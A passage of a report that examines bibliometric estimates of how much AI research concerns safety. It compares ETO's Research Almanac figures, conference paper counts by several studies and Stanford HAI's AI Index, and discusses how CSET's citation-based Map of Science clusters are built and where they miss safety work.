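No single organisation accounts for much of the literature. Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646 articles, just over 1% of the total, followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452) and Stanford (445). In the 2025 post, Google was among the top producers and Tsinghua was the only non-American institution in the top ten. Google now comes seventh, with 363 articles. Some of that fall may be because ETO does not combine an organisation's parts, so a paper from "Google Research" may not count towards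 "Google".

Google still leads the companies, ahead of Microsoft (326), IBM (241) and Amazon (194). OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so each has fewer articles than Baidu's 76. The order is very different when citations are counted instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the major American universities it tracks. The two rankings define the field differently, but a company with a few widely read papers can also get more citations than a university whose dozens of research groups publish hundreds of little-read ones.

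### The fall in the American share

Between the 2024 post and the current Almanac, the American share of safety articles fell by almost half.

| Edition | Safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share | American share of top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 post (2017–2022) | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | 58% |
| 2025 post (2018–2023) | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | 44% |
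| Current Almanac (2019–2024) | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 30% |

Faster growth elsewhere would explain the fall in the American share, but not the fall in the number of American articles from about 13,500 to 11,829. When ETO moved the window forward by a year, it dropped 2018 and added 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the added year was almost certainly larger than the dropped one, and the American total should have risen.

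The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) revised its data in October 2025, according to its change log, most likely between the 2025 post and the current figures. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, it replaced most of the affiliation records supplied by its sources with the results of its own matching system, and it dropped Web of Science, which removed about 7% of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so it would have reduced the American total from 13,500 to about 12,600, which is still too high. The corrected affiliations presumably account for the rest of the difference, and ETO warns that they lowered some countries' counts.

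At a constant growth rate, replacing 2018 with 2024 should have added about 1,100 American articles, for a total of 14,600. Subtracting 7% leaves 13,600, or 24% of 56,000. By this rough estimate, the American share would have fallen from 30% to 24% even without the new affiliations, which account for the other three points of the decline.

The drop from 40% to 30% is harder to break down by cause. ETO's log records no revision of affiliations at the time, yet the total rose by 15,000 articles in one step. If that increase came only from replacing 2017 with 2023 in the count, then 2023 had nearly 17,000 safety articles, more than twice as many as the year before. ETO did find an especially big jump in 2023, but it probably also added many articles from earlier years. If those added articles lacked affiliations, they would have lowered every country's share, because ETO includes such articles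 in the total but assigns them to no country.

Missing affiliations seem to be more common in safety articles than in AI articles generally. The ten leading countries account for at most 56% of the current safety articles, compared with 69% of all AI articles. The gap may arise because safety researchers rely heavily on preprints, whose records often omit the author's institution, although smaller countries could also account for it.

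A change in the safety classifier is a less likely cause, since ETO logged none. ETO did update the model that assigns articles to academic fields, but a separate classifier assigns the safety label.

The three percentages therefore do not form a time series. A comparison within the current data avoids this problem. If safety output grew at a constant rate in each of the ten leading countries, the American share of their combined output still fell, from about 48% in 2019 to 30% in 2024.

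### Citations per article

In the 2025 post, safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles averaged 16. ETO concludes that safety research is highly cited "pound for pound". The averages support this, but they don't show that safety research has more influence, because an average can be high for several reasons.

Average citation counts depend on a few very highly cited papers. Google's 363 safety articles average 199.5 citations, but the 119 on the top-cited list average 540 and the other 244 average 33. A third of the articles therefore hold almost nine-tenths of the citations. Skew doesn't explain all of the difference between safety and AI articles, however. Outside their respective top-cited lists, American safety articles average about 18 citations and American AI articles about 10.

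Safety articles get more citations partly because of where their authors work. American articles get more citations than Indian or Chinese ones in both safety and AI, and Americans write a larger share of the safety literature than of the AI literature. In the nine countries above, safety articles average 38 citations and AI articles average 24. If the AI articles had the same mix of countries as the safety articles, their average would be about 27, so the mix accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap.

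The age of the papers has the opposite effect. Safety has grown so fast that more of its articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations, so comparing articles of equal age would probably favour safety even more. The average for safety fell from 33 to 28 citations between the 2024 and 2025 posts, while the average for AI stayed at 16, as would be expected if many new safety papers had been added.

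Citing habits are the hardest factor to separate from influence. Papers in a subfield with long reference lists will have high citation averages even if nobody outside the subfield reads them. Review articles also tend to attract citations, and ETO's definition includes them. The average also doesn't show where the citations came from. Twenty-eight citations would be evidence of wider influence if they came from people who build models, but of a busy specialism if they came from other safety papers.

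ETO already has data for a fairer test, because its database records each article's citation percentile among all articles published in the same year. If safety articles are unusually successful, more than a tenth of them should be in the top tenth of that year's AI articles. The Almanac's top-cited list can't be used for this test because it takes the top tenth of safety articles, so it always contains 10% of them.

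### "Only 2%" in the press, and under other definitions

Semafor, which first published the 2024 estimate, reported that safety "accounts for only 2% of overall AI research" and wrote that this raised questions about public and private priorities. It acknowledged that ETO had used a broad definition and that 30,000 papers might seem like a lot for such a new technology. It also reported that 5% of the 172,621 American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers.

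DailyAI reported ETO's estimate as "less than 2%", although ETO's own totals give about 2.5%. It described the 2% as papers on "AI safety, ethics, robustness, or governance", which is too broad because ETO leaves out normative ethics and its definition makes public policy research less likely to count. DailyAI also concluded from the low percentage that safety is underrepresented, but that depends on how much safety research there ought to be, which publication counts cannot establish.

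*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which appeared before ETO's posts, estimated that about 2% of papers at top machine learning venues were relevant to safety, and added that most of the other 98% aim at building more powerful systems more quickly. The match with ETO's figure is a coincidence, because ETO's total also includes a vast amount of applied work published outside those venues. Nearly 200,000 of the AI articles from 2019 to 2024 concern medicine. The remark about the other 98% therefore does not apply to ETO's estimate, since medical applications such as reading X-rays are not attempts to build more powerful AI.

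A narrower definition of safety would lower the estimate considerably. Only 27% of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety still counted as safety under Silva and Oduro's definition. If the same proportion held for ETO's 56,000 articles, about 15,000 would remain, or 0.8% of AI research. This figure is only illustrative, because ETO's articles are a different and probably more varied set.

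A wider definition of safety could include the articles on the Almanac's separate page on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists about 33,000 articles there, 8,984 with a Chinese author and 6,064 with an American one. At least 2,200 of the Chinese articles are missing from ETO's safety count, which has only 6,772 articles from China, even though ETO's definition of safety includes adversarial inputs.

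The topic label may be too broad and include work on generative adversarial networks, which generate images and have nothing to do with attacks, or the safety classifier may miss a lot of real security research. If all 33,000 articles belonged in the safety count and none were already there, safety's share would rise to 4.8%, the upper limit for this change. The American lead over China would shrink from about 5,000 articles to about 2,100.

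## Counting safety and ethics papers at the main AI conferences

An average over six years of AI articles doesn't show how they changed from year to year. Conference papers can be counted by year because each conference publishes a complete list of the papers it accepted. Silva and Oduro did this for the main tracks of ten conferences. Seven are mainstream conferences, four on machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL). The other three are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access in algorithms. Their definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's.

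### Papers and shares

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years. But the conferences nearly tripled in size, so a subject that had become no more popular would still have nearly tripled its output. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the growth in safety's share:

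(1,282 / 34) / (20,160 / 6,946) = 37.7 / 2.90 ≈ 13.0.

If safety had kept its 2020 share of papers, it would have had about 99 in 2025. The number of safety papers did grow 38-fold, but part of that increase reflects the growth of machine learning as a whole.

Neither multiple is very reliable, because both start from only 34 papers. The true rise was 29-fold if the classifier missed ten safety papers in 2020, and 53-fold if it wrongly included ten. Either error would change the rise in safety papers' share, from 0.5% to 6.4%, by less than 0.2 percentage points.

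The number of ethics papers is misleading on its own because it nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, while their share of all papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. The share averaged 6.4% over the four years in between, so it ended the period slightly below its recent level. Silva and Oduro describe it as staying between 5% and 7% throughout, which is correct when the shares are rounded to whole percentages.

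Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but by only 69 papers. That margin is too small to trust, because the two models used to check the labels disagreed on 15% of papers about whether safety or ethics was central enough to count. The lead is much clearer at the mainstream conferences, with 1,255 safety papers against 836 on ethics. If safety includes reliability, it overtook ethics no later than 2025 and perhaps years earlier.

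The totals behind these shares look accurate. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) gives separate counts for NeurIPS and ICLR, and its yearly figures for 2020 to 2024 are all within 11 papers of Silva and Oduro's.

Another weakness of a pooled share is that it can rise merely because the conferences with the highest shares of safety papers grew fastest. ICLR grew more than fivefold over the period, while AAAI only doubled. However, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found similar shares of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so the unequal growth of those three can't explain much of the rise.

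### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Between 2023 and 2024 the conferences grew by 35% and the number of safety papers grew by 263%. Safety's share rose by 2.5 percentage points, and by another 2.4 the next year. This steep climb began in 2024 and was still going on when the series ended.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also finds the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. Its shares for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined are 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. These are reassuringly close to the shares in the table, though both studies sorted papers with language models and could share some mistakes. For ICLR and ICML in 2026, the share is 8.3%.

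Silva and Oduro note that the timing fits accounts that date the institutional rise of safety to 2023. ETO found a big jump in 2023, a year before the one at the conferences. Such a lag would be expected because ETO counts preprints, and a paper often circulates as a preprint for months before a conference publishes it.

Some of the rise may come from how the categories are defined. Silva and Oduro count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research but an attack on a large language model as safety research. A researcher who spent 2021 fooling image classifiers and 2024 fooling chatbots would have moved into safety without changing method or motive. Many researchers probably made this move. Subfields concerned with attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (6 papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770 papers).

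This can't be the whole explanation, because interpretability and the small related subfield of monitoring together grew from 19 papers to about 417 over the same years. Their share of all accepted papers rose more than sevenfold, which a switch from attacking classifiers to attacking chatbots would not have produced. If the share of reliability papers fell as safety's rose, relabelling is a likely cause. Silva and Oduro intend to release the labels needed to check this.

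### Where the papers appear

Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. They also found that 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at mainstream conferences. They conclude that the two fields publish in different places.

For safety, the 97.1% is less telling than it looks. Mainstream conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the study, so safety papers are spread over the two kinds of venue almost exactly as papers in general are. The contrast is easier to see as a share of what each kind of conference published:

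| Conferences | Accepted papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mainstream | 67,582 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Three ethics | 1,708 | 3.7% | about 85% |

Over the six years, safety papers made up a slightly larger share of papers at the ethics conferences than at the mainstream ones. In 2025 alone, their share was smaller at the ethics conferences (5.9%, compared with 6.4%). These figures give no sign that safety researchers avoid the ethics conferences more than other machine learning researchers do, although the 97.1% figure seems to support that complaint. A separate and fair criticism is that safety papers should be much more common at the ethics conferences, since AIES is about AI and society, and safety presumably matters to society.

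Ethics papers are concentrated, with about a third appearing at conferences that publish 2.5% of the corpus. These conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025.

Most papers from both literatures appear at the same large conferences. This shows that the papers passed through the same kind of peer review and that their authors had an opportunity to meet, but not that the two communities actually met. NeurIPS alone now accepts thousands of papers a year, and no attendee reads more than a tiny fraction of them.

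A conference can also separate the subjects internally. *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), the conference's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a special track on AI alignment. A study that recorded only the venue would not distinguish a paper in that track from a fairness paper in the main programme. Anyone who extends the series to 2026 but counts only main-track papers could find an apparent drop in safety research at AAAI, because papers in the alignment track would be left out.

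Safety researchers publish alongside only some ethics researchers. The ethics work at NeurIPS and ICML is mostly technical, and nearly half of the ethics papers there are about privacy. Work on governance, public participation and accountability appears mainly at FAccT and AIES, and rarely at machine learning conferences. A technical safety paper and a paper on community consultation are therefore unlikely to appear in the same proceedings.

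### What the safety papers are about

Each of the 2,182 safety papers has one main subfield.

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
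| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (containing a model that may be working against its operators) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Seven others | 81 | 3.7% |

The first three account for 72% of the papers. The 28 papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk make up 1.3%, which Silva and Oduro treat as the share of safety research that deals with catastrophic risk.

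That reading is too strong, because the list mixes methods with dangers and each paper can have only one main subfield. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception is about both interpretability (a method) and deception (a danger). If its main subfield is interpretability, it is missing from the 28. A red-teaming paper that tries to extract instructions for making a pathogen can be missed in the same way. Some neighbouring subfields also overlap with the four. Adding monitoring, third-party auditing and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) raises the total to 62 papers, or 2.8%. Adding scalable oversight as well raises it to 175, or 8.0%.

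Besides preprints and laboratory reports, Silva and Oduro excluded workshop papers, the datasets-and-benchmarks tracks and Findings, a second series of papers from the language-processing conferences. Excluding the benchmark tracks directly affects the count of dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests for models and so fit naturally in those tracks. Laboratories also have a reason to publish such tests in their own reports, since they run them on their own models and want the results available when the models are released.

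How many missing papers would it take to change the picture? For the four topics to reach 10% of safety research, there would have to be about 210 further papers on them, or 35 a year:

(28 + 210) / (2,182 + 210) ≈ 10%.

Many laboratories and institutes work on these topics, so 210 papers over six years seems quite possible. To match interpretability, however, the four topics would need more than 730 extra papers even if interpretability researchers had written no preprints, and they write a great many. The exclusions could therefore explain much of the gap between 1.3% and a share in the high single digits, but are unlikely to explain the gap between these topics and interpretability.

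Part of this can be tested without new data. Roytburg and Miller's collection already includes archived workshop papers and Findings papers, so running Silva and Oduro's prompts on them would show whether the absent topics appear there.

Agent foundations stayed about the same size, with 6 papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025, while the rest of the safety literature grew. Silva and Oduro write that the subfield almost disappeared, but they base this on its share of safety papers, which fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

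### Two other counts

Among 102,329 papers, Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety papers make up 2.8% of the total, or 3.4% if all the mixed papers are included. Silva and Oduro found a safety share of 3.1% over the six years. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness and explainability, so one would expect their share to be clearly larger than Silva and Oduro's.

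Their corpus lowers the figure because it lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, the year with the most safety papers, and because about half of it comes from language-processing venues, where 4.1% of papers passed both filters, compared with 6.7% at NeurIPS.

The keyword search probably lowers it further. The two studies' matched labels and totals give a rough idea of how much the search missed. Silva and Oduro's first screen classed 3,172 papers as safety, and only about 680 of these are among the papers they matched with Roytburg and Miller's corpus. After allowing for the two missing conferences and for titles that failed to match, Roytburg and Miller seem to have found roughly a third of them. The screen deliberately kept doubtful papers, so not every missing paper is a mistake. But the printed keywords include "AI alignment research" and "jailbreaking", and if the search required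 exact phrases, an abstract about "aligning language models" or a "jailbreak attack" would have matched neither.

The other count comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics. It counts papers on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency, and security and safety, at six of the ten conferences: AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The total rose from 489 papers in 2020 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety is the largest topic, with 641 papers in 2025, followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405) and privacy and data governance (248). The topic counts add up to more than 1,521 because a paper can belong to several topics.

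From 2020 to 2025, the security and safety papers come to 2,106, strikingly close to Silva and Oduro's 2,182. The agreement vanishes in the yearly figures:

| Year | Silva and Oduro, safety | Stanford HAI, security and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 168 |
| 2023 | 160 | 276 |
| 2024 | 580 | 521 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 641 |

With Silva and Oduro's totals for the six conferences as the denominator, security and safety papers rose from 3.1% of accepted papers in 2020 to 4.0% in 2025, a modest rise compared with the 13-fold one. The keywords probably explain much of the difference. The series comes from a keyword search followed by a manual check, and Reuel (2025) lists the keywords in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The security keywords include "fraud detection", "cybersecurity" and "adversarial attack", so the count was already substantial in 2020. They also include "red teaming"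 and "safety", but none of the lists includes "alignment" or "jailbreak", so a paper on alignment training counts only if it matches some other keyword. "Interpretability" is listed under transparency, which probably keeps much of Silva and Oduro's largest subfield out of the security count. The 2026 edition repeats the earlier counts, which suggests that it used the same keywords.

Stanford HAI puts responsible AI at about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences and calls that proportion flat since 2019. However, the share at individual conferences has changed sharply. It fell at AAAI from about 13% to 8% in a single year, and Reuel reported a fall at NeurIPS from 13.8% in 2023 to 9.0% in 2024, alongside a rise at ICML from 3.4% to 8.2%. Researchers had no obvious reason to leave NeurIPS for ICML in such numbers, so changes in the abstracts or web pages available for searching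 seem a more likely explanation.

The figures by country should be read with the same caution. According to Stanford HAI, China went from 322 responsible AI papers in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the United States fell from 788 to 394. That would mean American output halved in a year when the total grew by 19%. The 2024 figures are also uncertain, since Reuel gave 268 for China and 669 for the United States, out of the same total of 1,278. A change in how the AI Index assigns papers to countries could have produced much of this reversal, as new affiliation data did in ETO's figures.

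### How 6.4% and 2% can both be right

Silva and Oduro's 6.4% and ETO's estimate of about 2% refer to different years, so they don't necessarily conflict. ETO's figure is an average over a period ending in 2022 or, in the later edition, 2023. From 2020 to 2023, the papers Silva and Oduro counted as safety research made up 0.9% of accepted papers, less than ETO's figure. That share first passed 2% in 2024.

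Averaged over their whole periods, all four sources give similar shares:

| Source | Period | Safety papers | Share of papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Stanford HAI | 2020–2025 | 2,106 | 3.9% |
| ETO, current data | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3.0% |

The resemblance is mostly coincidence, because ETO's broad definition of safety raises its share and the very large number of applied papers among its AI articles lowers it.

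Those applied papers also explain why the database can barely register a boom at the conferences. If the conferences supply a fraction *w* of all AI articles, and safety's share is *c* at the conferences and *r* everywhere else, then its overall share is

s = wc + (1 − w)r.

The ten conferences accepted 49,130 papers from 2020 to 2024, and ETO has about 1.84 million AI articles for 2019 to 2024, so *w* is roughly 0.03. With *r* held constant, a rise in *c* from 0.5% to 6.4% adds 0.03 × 5.9, or less than 0.2 percentage points, to the overall share. Rounding the share to a whole number, as in ETO's 2%, could easily hide an increase that small.

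## Finding safety research in a map of all science

CSET's Map of Science groups the world's research literature into tens of thousands of clusters based on citations, whereas a classifier labels each paper by its title and abstract. Searching the clusters can therefore find safety papers that use none of the expected words.

### How the map is built

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe how they produced the original clusters:

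1. They merged four databases, one of them Chinese, and removed duplicates. That left 108.9 million articles with at least one reference or citation on record, of which 54.7 million had both.
2. They linked two articles whenever one cited the other, which gave about 1.4 billion links.
3. They ran the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a network into densely connected groups, on the 54.7 million articles.
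4. They dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 articles, because the small ones were noisy and unstable. This reduced 224,000 clusters to 126,915.
5. They put each leftover article into the cluster with which it had the most citation links.

The finished map held 104.9 million articles, or about 830 per cluster.

The Leiden algorithm looks for the division with the highest modularity, a score for how far the links inside clusters exceed what chance would produce. With an adjustable resolution, γ, the score has the form

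Q = Σ (L_c − γE_c),

where L_c is the number of links inside cluster c, E_c is the number expected there by chance, and the sum runs over all clusters. Each article starts as a cluster of its own. The algorithm moves articles one at a time into neighbouring clusters when that raises the score, and breaks up clusters whose parts are poorly connected. It then treats each cluster as a single point and starts again, until no move helps.

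The analyst sets the typical size of a cluster by choosing γ. Joining two clusters raises Q only if there are more than γ times as many links between them as expected by chance. Suppose papers on fooling image classifiers and papers on fooling text classifiers have 60 links between them, when 20 would be expected by chance. They form one cluster at γ = 2 and two at γ = 4. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values and kept the one that brought the average cluster size closest to their target of several hundred articles. So whether adversarial attacks count as one topic or two depends partly on how large the analysts wanted a topic to be.

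To place the clusters on the page, they measured the strength of cluster A's tie to cluster B:

strength = (citation links between A and B) / (all of A's links to other clusters).

The map's developers kept each cluster's 20 strongest ties and used a layout program that puts strongly tied clusters close together. A tie's strength depends on which cluster it is measured from. If a small safety cluster has half its outside links with a huge deep learning cluster, the tie has a strength of 0.5 from the safety side and perhaps 0.001 from the other. Distances on the map are also only rough, because an exact layout would need thousands of dimensions, according to ETO's documentation. The link counts are therefore a better guide than the map to how close safety is to another subject.

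Two subjects can also have separate clusters even though their researchers often cite one another. In test runs, modularity averaged 0.183. The standard version of this score is the share of citation links that stay inside a cluster minus the share expected by chance, which is close to zero for clusters this small. The average therefore suggests that fewer than a fifth of links stayed inside a cluster. Rahkovsky and colleagues also found that, on average, only 24.3% of a review article's references were in the same cluster as the review.

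Both figures barely changed when Rahkovsky and colleagues varied the random starting point, which they took as a sign of stability. But an overall score can stay the same while individual articles change clusters, and ETO now says that articles often do change clusters from one run to the next.

### Toner and Acharya's search

Toner and Acharya used an early version of the map to look for work on interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to write the goal down in advance.

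The researchers drew up 25 search terms using three overviews of AI safety. They then found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the terms and at least 50% were AI papers. After reading 20 to 30 recent titles from each, they removed 29 clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction (presumably caught by the search term "error correction"). Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the remaining 13 and dropped the clusters in which fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

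| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, interpretable | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
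| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to help train robots | 435 | 62% |

The margin of error is 10 percentage points either way. However, Toner and Acharya's appendix gives lower estimates for two of the reward learning clusters, 56% instead of 81% and 59% instead of 62%. They found it hard to decide whether imitation learning, in which a robot copies a demonstration, counts as relevant. If they changed their minds about it, that could explain the larger difference.

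The 40% threshold made little difference to the result. The most relevant rejected cluster was 28% relevant and the least relevant accepted cluster was at least 56% relevant, so any threshold in between would have selected the same eight clusters. The five rejected clusters held 2,775 papers, of which about 530 were relevant at the estimated rates.

The two most-cited papers in the robustness clusters both helped introduce adversarial examples. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2014), reported that tiny changes to a picture of a school bus could make a classifier label it an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by two of the same researchers and a new collaborator, offered an explanation. The clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017. China's output rose fast between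 2018 and 2020, but the United States stayed clearly ahead.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, is the most-cited interpretability paper, with more than twice the citations of the next. It introduced a way to see what the inner layers of an image classifier respond to. In interpretability research, the European Union was close behind the United States, and China was far behind both. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have helped, because some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

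Reward learning grew more steadily than the other areas. Its three most-cited works are a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations and two papers on inverse reinforcement learning, from 2004 and 2000. The European Union ranked second to the United States but had grown little recently, while China grew substantially between 2015 and 2019 to reach third place. Toner and Acharya found that much of this work was done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. A count of safety papers by purpose would exclude many of these papers, though safety researchers may well use their methods.

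Toner and Acharya compare their 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in clusters where most papers are about AI, and conclude that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. The ratio is 0.8%, or about 0.7% if only the relevant papers are counted. ETO's later figure of about 2% comes from a classifier that uses a much broader definition of safety and can identify safety papers in any cluster.

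### A separate cluster on AI risks and futures

Toner and Acharya describe one more cluster in an appendix. Its 1,268 papers cover artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, public perceptions of AI, the philosophy of intelligence and a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of the cluster relevant, but it didn't meet their requirement that at least half the papers be AI papers. Its most-cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book forecasting that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence within decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is next, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

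This is an unexpected position for *Concrete Problems*, which AI researchers wrote for other AI researchers. It suggests that around 2020 the paper's closest citation ties were with general discussions of AI's future rather than with experiments on adversarial examples or reward learning. If so, the literature published under the name "AI safety" was somewhat separate from much of the relevant technical work.

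The evidence for this is weak, though, because the map puts each paper in a single cluster. A paper with 300 links to philosophy and 290 to robustness could be placed in the philosophy cluster. Counting the links between this cluster and the eight technical ones would show how separate they were, but Toner and Acharya do not report those numbers. Their test for AI papers also makes clusters of this kind hard to find, since philosophical and policy work about AI often doesn't count as AI research.

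### What a cluster search misses

Toner and Acharya warn that many relevant papers probably lie in clusters that failed their tests. Their example is reward learning research that uses deep reinforcement learning, which may end up in a general cluster on that technique. If a general cluster had 10,000 papers, and 3% of them were about safety and used the search terms, the cluster would not make the list of 42. Its 300 safety papers would go uncounted, which is more than the smallest of the eight clusters contributes.

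The method also dissolves any cluster with fewer than 50 articles, so a new topic, such as scheming, can't have its own cluster until enough people have written about it and cited one another.

Heavily cited topics, by contrast, appear very clearly on the map. The cluster on adversarial examples contains 72% of the robustness papers. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the topic's prestige has led researchers to neglect related problems. That may be true, but their search also favoured the topic. They used "adversarial example" as a search term and left out "distributional shift", the problem of a system facing conditions unlike its training data, because that phrase is common throughout machine learning. The clustering probably favours the topic too. Nearly everyone who writes about adversarial examples can cite the same few founding papers, whereas someone whose X-ray classifier fails at a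 new hospital is likely to cite other work on X-rays.

Clusters also don't last. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* records that in August 2021 CSET linked more data to the map, adopted a more stable clustering method and gave every cluster a new number. Toner and Acharya had already identified their clusters, so none of these still existed in its original form when they published in February 2022. They list the closest match for each one, but a match can be loose. One cluster they rejected had no theme they could identify and included papers on negotiation and English classes, while a later CSET study describes its closest match as a cluster on explainable reinforcement learning.

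### Later searches and newer maps

That later study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST, including "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "transparency". It then kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers used one of the terms. Four of these are the closest matches to clusters in the table above: adversarial examples, data poisoning, testing and verification, and interpretable neural networks. The reward learning clusters are missing, as one would expect, since none of the 13 terms relates to reward learning.

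The wider vocabulary also brought in ethics, with separate clusters for algorithmic fairness, gender bias in language processing and differential privacy. At this resolution every specialism gets its own cluster, so even fairness and gender bias, both ethics topics, are separate. The distance between a fairness cluster and an adversarial-examples cluster therefore does not in itself show a divide between ethics and safety.

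Toney and Probasco also counted the clusters in which each term appears. "Safety" occurs in AI papers from 9,120 clusters and "fairness" in 958, which makes safety research look far more scattered than fairness research. However, much of this difference comes from the broad use of the word "safety". The count includes, for example, papers on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets.

Large clusters dominate this study as well. Of the ten papers that the 18 clusters cite most, five belong to the cluster on adversarial examples and three to the cluster on interpretable models. The other two are about federated learning, a way to train a shared model without pooling the data. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that the 18 clusters gained 29,858 articles over five years. ETO's classifier labelled about as many articles as safety research at the time, but the two sets only partly overlap.

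In its 2024 post on safety research, ETO named five themes among the prominent, fast-growing safety clusters: data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data). Fairness and gender bias are on the list because ETO defines safety broadly.

The map's filter for AI safety is also loose. It returns every cluster in which at least 10% of the articles from the past five years carry the safety label, according to ETO. A cluster with no safety papers could pass if the classifier wrongly flagged its articles at the 13% rate found in ETO's check.

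ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* set a stricter threshold of at least 2,000 articles in five years and a growth rate in the top tenth, and found 21 AI clusters that met it. Under safety and security, it lists gender bias in large language models, the manipulation of facial recognition systems and models that leak their training data, but not alignment.

ETO rebuilt the map in December 2025 because some of the old clusters contained articles on wildly different subjects merely because one cited another, according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. The new method combines the citation network with a network of similar titles and abstracts. ETO runs the Leiden algorithm five times and discards citation links between papers that land in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. It then clusters the pruned network again, dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles and reattaches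 the remaining articles. The new map has nearly 92,000 clusters, which do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

The change makes clusters better for finding safety research but worse for measuring separation. Papers D and E in the invented corpus near the beginning of this report were about almost the same thing, but neither cited the other, so the old method had no link to join them. The new method could group them because their abstracts are similar, and a researcher who saw them in one cluster might conclude that the two authors knew each other's work.

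Recent papers also do not affect the cluster boundaries, because ETO forms clusters only from articles more than 1,000 days old and adds newer ones afterwards. For a map made in December 2025, that excludes everything published after about March 2023. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted at conferences between 2020 and 2025, 85% appeared in the last two years, so almost none of those papers can have affected the boundaries. ETO adds a recent paper on scheming to the existing cluster it is most strongly connected to, which may well be a general one on language models.

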